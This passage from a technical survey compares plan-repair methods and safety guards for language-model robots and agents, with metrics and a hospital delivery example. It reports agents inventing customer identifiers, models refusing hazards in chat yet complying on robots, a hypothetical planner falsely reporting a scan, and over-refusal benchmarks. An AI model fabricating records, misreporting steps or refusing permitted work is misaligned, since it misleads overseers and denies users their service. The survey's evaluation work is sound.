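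| *LOGIV* | Failed condition and the actions that depend on it | Unfinished actions that can still work | The plan reaches the goal in the symbolic model |
| *EvoPlan* | Failed action and the condition it lacked | No fixed part, but plans that run further rank higher | The plan is valid in the symbolic model, and the robot's motions satisfy a learned constraint |
| *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* | Typed errors with suggested fixes | Whatever a second language model keeps | The second language model found no errors |

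A language model that rewrites a whole plan often changes steps that were fine. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) measured this on 104 failed runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Only 40% of the repaired plans from one type of planner and 38% from another were readable by the program and kept every completed step unchanged. On 38 failed runs in TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 55% and 74%.

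*GAVEL* limits such changes by calling the language model only when the program can't derive a correction from its own model of the robot's actions. If the robot is too far from a cup to grasp it, the program inserts a drive to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, it also inserts an action that opens the door. The hospital's drop-off rule would suit this method if a designer made scanning a precondition of delivery, because the program could then insert goto(scan). The isolation rule would not suit it, because no preparatory action makes entering the room acceptable.

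The main test used 100 long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation benchmark, with two small language models. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Error reports to the language model | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Corrections from the action model | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Both | 88.8% | 91.8% |

GAVEL also helps stronger models. On 100 instructions that each contained several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.6% to 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 38.6% to 99.4%.

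*LOGIV* uses Fast Downward, a classical planner, rather than a language model to compute the new fragment of the plan. A vision-language model interprets the camera images. In simulation, average success rose from 71.7% to 82.3% on ten tasks for two-armed robots from one benchmark, and from 42.3% to 57.7% on ten from another. On real robots, successes rose from 12 to 17 out of 30 trials. When the researchers replaced local repair with replanning all remaining actions, the robot needlessly repeated an average of 1.6 actions instead of 0.2. Success under disturbances also fell from 60% to 54%, but with 100 episodes per setting this difference could be chance.

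*EvoPlan* keeps a population of candidate plans, which a language model edits. A valid plan scores 1. Any other plan scores

0.1 + 0.7 × k/n,

where n is the number of actions in the plan and k is how many of them run before the first failure. In a block-stacking example, the first candidate failed after 3 of 10 actions and scored 0.31. The second scored 0.80 because all 16 of its actions ran, although it missed the goal. The third scored 0.55, and the fourth reached the goal in 8 actions.

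This score measures how far a plan runs, not how much of the request it fulfils. If the hospital encoded its safety rules as preconditions, the original unsafe plan would score 0.33, while plans B and C would both score 0.80. It would not rank a delivery to the nurses' station above stopping at the pharmacy.

The population search isn't clearly worth its complexity either. On 100 block puzzles with misleading action names, a simple loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88, while two runs of the population search solved 82 and 74. The population search did find shorter plans, averaging 1.25 actions more than the optimum on the puzzles that all three runs solved, compared with 2.24 for the simple loop.

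The construction scheduler in *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* is meant to make the smallest possible edits to GPT-4's draft, but a second language model does both the checking and the editing, and no program measures how far the edited plan is from the draft. In one of its two simulated tasks, the draft left a corner of a grid unscanned. Llama 4 fixed this by adding one scan, which added 1 time unit. Mistral 7B added three scans and changed two other steps, which added 4 to 6 time units. Both plans counted as feasible, even though Mistral's changed the draft more than necessary.

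### What approval secures

A plan approved by a sound checker satisfies the formulas in the world model, just as a plan found by search does, even if the language model that wrote it is unreliable. This protection weakens if the language model can also change the formulas. In the system of Dai and colleagues, the model writes both the plan and the temporal constraints, and it can revise either when they conflict. With GPT-5, 128 of 140 runs produced a motion that satisfied the model's own constraints, but only 123 did what the user had asked. A hospital should therefore keep its safety formulas where the model can't edit them.

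EvoPlan's motion constraint comes from recordings of acceptable driving or walking-pace navigation, and from copies that a program has deliberately made worse. Nobody has to write the constraint by hand, but one that the researchers tested flagged only 52% of the 1,696 occasions when a simulated robot touched a person. It also raised false alarms in 22% of the periods without contact.

If the attempts run out before any plan has passed the checks, GAVEL's algorithm, as printed, still executes plans. It keeps the best candidate so far by ranking plans first on whether they run, then on whether they reach the goal, and only then on whether they are safe. A hospital would need to add a step that refuses to execute an unapproved plan.

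The loop can also miss a repair that exists. EvoPlan's simple loop failed 12 of the block puzzles with misleading names, though all of them had solutions, which Fast Downward found. Lim and colleagues assume that every job is achievable, so their tests don't show how the loop behaves when it should report that no safe plan exists. They leave to future work whether repeated attempts converge on a safe plan.

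The loop does not necessarily find the closest repair. In an example from Dai and colleagues, truck 1 must drive from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and truck 2 from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with distances in metres. They travel at 1 metre per second, must arrive within 20 seconds and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If both took direct routes, they would collide in the middle. The model's first revision avoids the collision but sends truck 2 on a 37-metre detour, which misses the deadline. Its second revision sends both trucks along the sides of the square. Each drives 20 metres and arrives exactly at the deadline, so the plan passes.

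A smaller change would have been enough. Truck 1 could keep its direct route if truck 2 drove to (0, 5) first and then straight to its destination. Truck 2 would arrive after about 16 seconds, and the trucks would stay more than 3 metres apart. The loop didn't search for this plan because the other one had already passed.

### When to search and when to rewrite

Search is the better choice when people can write down the map, the rules and the penalties. The EvoPlan paper reports that the search planner Fast Downward did as well as EvoPlan or better, and used fewer resources, whenever the goal used the same vocabulary as the action model. When the vocabularies differed, such as "heated" in the goal and "hot" in the action model, Fast Downward solved 44% of the household tasks and none of the block puzzles, while EvoPlan solved 97% to 100%.

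This comparison is weaker evidence about rewriting than it seems, because EvoPlan uses a single call to the language model to translate the goal into the planner's vocabulary, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, ran without that translation. With it, Fast Downward would probably have solved these tasks too. The language model may have helped here mainly by translating the goal.

The case for rewriting is stronger when nobody has formalised how to do the task. GAVEL completed 92.6% of 500 multi-task instructions, compared with 60.2% for a planner that works out its actions from the difference between the current scene and the goal. That planner failed every instruction that required an appliance. To wash a plate, for instance, the robot has to run the dishwasher, which a comparison of the two scenes doesn't reveal. A nurse's request for "everything for a dressing change" poses the same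 kind of problem. Lim and colleagues add that a violation alone doesn't determine how to revise a plan, since the right change can depend on which robots are free and how far the work has got.

Rewriting also takes time. EvoPlan took a median of 18 seconds to produce an approved new plan on a real robot. A delivery robot can wait that long at the dock, but it needs a shield in the meantime if people are moving around it.

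Several papers combine the two approaches in different ways. Dai and colleagues let the language model divide the mission into tasks while a synthesis tool computes the motions. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks the plan while the language model is still generating it, so a mistake can be corrected before the model adds steps that depend on it. *Grab a Coffee* (2026), which isn't specific to robots, still guarantees a minimal edit. An exact algorithm first finds all valid repairs with the fewest changes, and a generative model then chooses one of them. If no repair exists, the program reports that.

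All of these approaches must translate reliably between ordinary language and the formal plan. Dantas and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to minimal repair for language model agents, because the translation has to work in both directions.

In the hospital example, the language model could propose edit rules instead of plans. If the nurse mentions that a colleague is waiting at the station, the model could suggest a lower penalty for delivering there, and the search would find the best safe plan under the new penalties. If the model misunderstood the nurse, the robot might deliver the item to the wrong place, but it still wouldn't go through the isolation room because the search only returns safe plans.

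## Testing what safety costs in task performance

A robot can stay safe by never leaving its dock, so a test of a repair system has to measure both safety and usefulness on the same tasks. Some of those tasks have to start with plans that need repair.

### What to measure

Suppose the test has n tasks. For task i, let cᵢ be 1 if the robot did everything the user asked and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be 1 if it broke a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the average of cᵢ and the violation rate is the average of vᵢ. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two in the safe success rate:

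safe success rate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ(1 − vᵢ).

The safe success rate has to be calculated from the individual runs. If half the runs complete the task and half break a rule, the rate could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how many runs do both.

Unfinished tasks should also be counted separately. *SafeMind* (2025) does this for long household tasks. One agent it tested, LLM-Planner, completed 42% safely, completed 8% unsafely and left 50% incomplete. Its rate of unsafe completions is low in large part because it left half the tasks unfinished.

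Task completion is too coarse a measure for evaluating a repair system. The table gives scores for four outcomes of the nurse's request. Added travel is the route's length minus 4, the length of the shortest route when no safety rules apply.

| Outcome | Breaks a rule | Safe success | Penalty | Added travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's plan, unrepaired | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| A: ward by the scan corridor | no | yes | 0 | 3 |
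| B: nurses' station | no | no | 3 | – |
| D: stay at the dock | no | no | 24 | – |

Plans B and D count equally toward the safe success rate, so only the deviation cost distinguishes them. A fairer measure is a plan's excess, which is its deviation cost minus the lowest deviation cost of any safe plan. Searching the product graph finds that minimum. On the full map, B has an excess of 3. If the route from the corridor to the ward closes, B becomes the best safe plan and its excess is 0.

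The dashes are there because travel is only comparable between runs that did the same job. If added travel were averaged over all runs, a robot that refused every request would look efficient. Delay should also be compared only between runs that did the same job, and it should include the time spent computing, waiting for a route to clear and waiting for a person to answer.

Intervention rates are easy to misread because papers calculate them differently. Sah and colleagues count the share of runs in which the checker rejected at least one action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, which presents a guardrail for simulated driving, Pandya, Bland and colleagues count the share of time steps. A checker that intervenes once in every run of 100 steps has a rate of 100% by the first method and 1% by the second. Pandya and colleagues also point out that a high rate isn't necessarily bad, because a weak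 planner needs frequent correction. The share of interventions that stopped a safe action is a more useful measure.

The tester also has to decide when to check safety conditions. *EMBGuard* (2026) reports that IS-Bench, a benchmark of 161 simulated scenes with 388 hazards, has some conditions that must hold before each action and others that must hold only at the end of the task. The isolation rule has to be checked at every step, because the robot finishes at the ward whether or not it drove through the isolation room.

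Dantas and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between systems on three measures: the share of the site's safety rules that the system can express, its safe success rate, and its overhead. The buyer sets a minimum share of rules and a maximum overhead, then takes the qualifying system with the highest safe success rate. None of the 38 studies they reviewed reports all three measures consistently enough to apply this selection rule. A buyer of a repair system would also want a limit on the average penalty.

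### Three groups of tasks

The test needs three groups of requests, with a separate score for each.

- **Safe requests.** The planner's natural plan already obeys the rules. "Fetch an item from the pharmacy and take it to the nurses' station" is one, because the direct route passes the scan corridor. The system should return the plan unchanged.
- **Requests with a safe near-alternative.** The nurse's delivery to the ward belongs here. The system should return plan A, or plan B if the route from the corridor to the ward is closed.
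- **Requests to refuse.** "Wait in the isolation room" has no permitted substitute, so the system should report that it has no plan, and why.

A guard that passes every safe plan and otherwise parks the robot at the dock would get full marks on the safe requests and on the refusals, but none on the group in between. A good repair program would get full marks on all three. Without the middle group, the two would get the same score.

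RoboGuard's test has no middle group. The planner completed all ten of Ravichandran and colleagues' safe tasks even without the guard. The parking guard would therefore also have scored 100%, so RoboGuard's 100% is not evidence of how well it repairs plans.

Each group also needs enough tasks. A system that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure. A system that fails 3% of the time has about the same chance of completing 100.

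Testers should measure refusals on the robot or in a simulator, not in a chat window. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that six models refused 72% of hazardous requests in text, but only 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled a physical robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, yet neither refused any of their 201 trials on the robot. The models refused about as rarely in simulation, so testing in a simulator would have revealed the problem.

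Asking a question should count as a separate outcome. Derner (2026) notes in *CATWAY* that a recent robot benchmark scores asking and refusing the same. But a question such as "Would the station do?" takes the nurse a few seconds to answer and may lead to plan B, while a refusal leaves her to make the delivery herself.

### What λ changes and what it doesn't

The search minimizes travel plus λ times the penalty, so test results depend on the choice of λ. The table lists the hospital's thresholds from earlier and what the robot does between them.

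| λ | Plan | Travel | Penalty | Enters the isolation room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | D: stay at the dock | 0 | 24 | no |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | C: pharmacy only | 2 | 12 | no |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | B: nurses' station | 5 | 3 | no |
| Above 2/3 | A: ward | 7 | 0 | no |

Two plans tie at each boundary, which equals the extra travel divided by the penalty avoided. Going to the pharmacy instead of staying put adds 2 units of travel and avoids 12 in penalties, which gives 2/12 = 1/6. Continuing to the station adds 3 and avoids 9, which gives 1/3. Going to the ward instead of the station adds 2 and avoids 3, which gives 2/3.

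The robot never enters the isolation room, whatever the value of λ, because the program deletes the trap before searching. λ only affects the trade-off between the robot's effort and the nurse's service.

The unsafe plan's total is 4 for any λ, so it would be chosen for every λ above 1/6 if the trap nodes had stayed in the graph with no penalty.

The same figures show how much the safety rules reduce task performance, measured as the total of the best safe plan minus the total of the best plan when no rules apply.

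- Below λ = 1/6 the price is 0.
- From 1/6 to 1/3 it is 12λ − 2.
- From 1/3 to 2/3 it is 1 + 3λ.
- Above 2/3 it is 3, the length of the detour.

When λ is 0.1, the robot stays at the dock with or without the safety constraints, so a test will show no loss in task performance from adding them. A small reported loss is hard to interpret unless the report also includes how much the robot got done.

Trying many values of λ may not reveal every useful plan. Suppose the penalty for the station were 6. Plan B's total would be 5 + 6λ, which is worse than plan A's for any λ above 1/3 and worse than plan C's for any λ below 1/2. These ranges cover every value of λ, so the robot would never choose the station on this map. It would still go there if the ward became unreachable and λ was above 1/2. Testers should therefore close routes as well as vary λ.

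### The verifier tax

The best-known evidence that safety checks can fail to produce safe, finished work comes from Sah and colleagues, who used software agents for customer service. The agents worked on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline and a shop. In it, an agent talks to a customer, changes database records and has to follow a written policy, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing a booking.

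Sah and colleagues compared three agent designs. In the first, the agent acted directly. In the second, its proposed actions went to a verifier, a language model with the policy in its prompt, and the agent could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts. The third used a verifier without the policy. They ran each design three times on 165 tasks with each of two models, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and Sah and colleagues call this extra computation and conversation the "verifier tax".

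| Model and domain | No verifier: completed | No verifier: safe success | Policy verifier: completed | Policy verifier: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table, adding a verifier never lowered the safe success rate (SSR), which was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. The verifier also failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that enforcement destroys safe success, although people often interpret the result that way and Dantas and colleagues list "Enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's main claims.

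Rejections don't explain much of the failure either. Across the designs with a verifier, runs with no rejections or software errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with rejections but no software errors. Both models are small, and Sah and colleagues say much larger ones might recover better.

The 94% interception rate is for one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and it probably leaves out many violations that an audit of the logs counted. The audit found made-up or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. Both figures could in principle be correct, because one bad action is enough to make a run unsafe. But a verifier that stopped 94% of these identifiers would have rejected about 16 for each one it let through, which would have required far more rejections than the roughly 2,500 in the whole study.

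### Does the result carry over to robots?

The cause of most violations applies less to a delivery robot, which has fewer opportunities to act on invented information. In one retail run, a customer didn't want to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. If a robot's planner invents a room, the navigation program can't find it. The nearest equivalent would be a planner that reports an item as scanned without sending the robot to the scan corridor. This would get past the checker only if the checker relied on the planner's report instead of the robot's position.

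The problem of having no way forward after a rejection does carry over, as when a guard blocks the isolation room and offers no alternative way to meet the nurse's request. In the *RoboSafe* tests described earlier, a guardrail that could only block actions halved the share of long household tasks that agents completed safely. That share was also low to begin with, as unguarded agents produced a safe plan for only 10% of the long tasks and carried out 8% safely. Most failures therefore came in planning, before there was any action for a guard to block.

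*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) covers web, phone and robot tasks. The best of 13 agents completed 35.19% of them without breaking a safety rule. This is much better than 5%, but it confirms that safe completion is hard outside customer service. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of a guard. Dantas and colleagues report a more encouraging result for ProbGuard, a monitor that predicts violations from records of earlier runs. It cut unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65.37% while they still completed 80.4% of tasks.

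Safety measures can also reduce a physical robot's performance in ways that a token count doesn't measure. For example, a walking robot's average speed dropped when SafeTap shielded it. But a robot has an advantage over the customer service agent, because a program can use the robot's map to compute another route.

So the 5% shouldn't be used as a forecast for robots. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low", their lowest grade, meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. There is a much stronger case for measuring safe success directly, since a high interception rate is evidently a poor indicator of it.

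### Guards that offer an alternative

Dantas and colleagues report that nearly all enforcement systems for language model agents block or abort. They name one exception, Agent-C, which can substitute a single compliant action. Their survey probably understates what exists, because when they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that they had missed the first time. Still, their judgment is consistent with the verifier tax, and three systems show what changes when a guard gives the agent something to do next.

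*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. For instance, the agent must identify a customer before opening that customer's order. While the model is writing an action, a logic solver checks whether the sequence of actions including the new one could still satisfy the rules. If it couldn't, Agent-C goes back and has the model write a different action. With commercial models, whose word-by-word probabilities aren't available, it prompts the model again instead. If the attempts run out, the agent performs a harmless error action, so Agent-C guarantees that the agent follows the rules but not that it completes the task.

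*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks whole plans. The language model writes a plan with branches, and before the agent acts, a proof program checks that every action's preconditions hold, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model receives a diagnosis and can retry up to eight times. During execution, a monitor blocks any action that breaks a rule, and the agent consults the plan for the remaining steps. In the hospital, if the robot had plan A and its language model still proposed the isolation room, the monitor would block the move and the plan would show the scan corridor as the next stop.

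Both teams tested customer service agents on versions of τ-bench. He et al. added 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files, documents and terminals, for a total of 207 tasks. The table gives results for some of the models.

| System, model and tasks | Runs with no violation, unguarded | Runs with no violation, guarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
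| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7% | 100% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 55.8% | 100% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

As with the Safety Chip, the 100% figures follow from the design. The safe success rates are more informative. They rose in every row, and even the unguarded GPT-5 scored far above the 5% in the verifier tax study. The teams count violations differently, so the exact gap means little, but the very low rates in that study aren't inherent to τ-bench.

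Replacing unsafe actions isn't always better than blocking them. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, set up only to reject bad actions, had a safe success rate of 38.7%, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C. But AgentSpec allowed violations in about a fifth of the runs. Agent-C averaged 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 for the unguarded agent.

He and colleagues argue that safety and utility "need not be traded off". That holds for their airline and retail tasks, but less well for Toolathlon. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without violations. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the violations were. One rule, for example, requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and many users would accept a violation of that rule to get the file.

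In the airline tests, He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, a verified plan with reusable parts gave a safe success rate of 38%. Adding the monitor raised this to 62%, while the share of tasks completed, safely or not, stayed at 62%. Blocking therefore turned unsafe successes into safe ones, which the verifier in the other study failed to do. The team didn't try the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the recovery the plan made possible. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so a fresh set of tasks would be a fairer test.

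ReGuard, a guardrail by Pandya and colleagues, uses a small language model instead of formulas. The model learns from simulated driving to estimate how close the car will come to an obstacle or the road's edge if it does its best to avoid them from now on. If the estimate for a proposed action is positive, the car takes that action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained together with the model chooses a safer one. The learned estimate approximates the safe set that a shield computes exactly.

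When the fallback policy drove all the time, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that knew the obstacles' true positions reached the goal safely in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%. In another test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, and did so when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%.

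Those failure rates would be unacceptable in a hospital, and they aren't guaranteed to hold on a new road. ReGuard's monitor also detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy couldn't recover. A guard that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate of all, because the simulation ended whenever it did so, but the car reached its goal no more often than with no guard. On a real road, stopping isn't always possible or safe.

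### Rules that are too cautious

Suppose the program that writes the hospital's rules counts the pharmacy as a place for drop-offs:

¬(pharmacy ∨ ward ∨ station) W scan.

The robot can reach the scan corridor only through the pharmacy, so it can never leave the dock. Its violation rate is zero and it refuses every harmful request, so only testing it with safe requests would reveal the mistake. Staff may notice the problem first and stop using the robot, since outright refusal can reduce trust and cooperation (*When Robots Say No*, 2025).

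The usual way to detect over-caution is to pair each hazardous request with a similar harmless one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) did this for 72 models. On average they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A model's refusal rate on harmless requests had almost no correlation with its violation rate (−0.099), so a hospital can't infer one from the other and has no reason to accept an over-cautious robot in order to get a safe one. The benchmark tested the models' own judgment, but the same kind of pairs would work for temporal logic formulas. For example, "deliver to the ward after the scan" could be the harmless version of "deliver to the ward without a scan".

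On a small map, a tester can compare the guard with an ideal one. Solving the game against the surroundings gives the exact set of actions after which the robot can still stay safe. The share of these actions that the guard blocks measures its caution. Pandya and colleagues make a similar comparison for ReGuard, using the version that knows where the obstacles are. ReGuard wrongly ruled out 1% of the actions from which a safe recovery was possible, while GPT-5, set to minimal thinking, wrongly ruled out 94%.

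Some refusals come from a missing fact rather than a strict rule. In the physical trials of *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, one agent declined a task because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". That request was hazardous, but the agent would also refuse a harmless one if it lacked the same fact. To separate the two causes, the tester can add the fact to the world model and run the task again. If the robot still refuses, the rule is probably too broad.

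Removing rules one at a time doesn't always show which ones reduce task performance. In the hospital, the shortest plan still has length 7 without the isolation rule, because the robot has to scan the item before delivering it, and without the drop-off rule, because the robot has to avoid the isolation room. Removing both rules cuts the route to 4. The tester therefore has to try pairs as well, which means 45 extra searches for a list of ten rules. These searches belong in a simulator. A rule that greatly lengthens the route isn't necessarily too cautious. The hospital may well accept a detour of 3 units to keep the robot out of the isolation room and have every item scanned.
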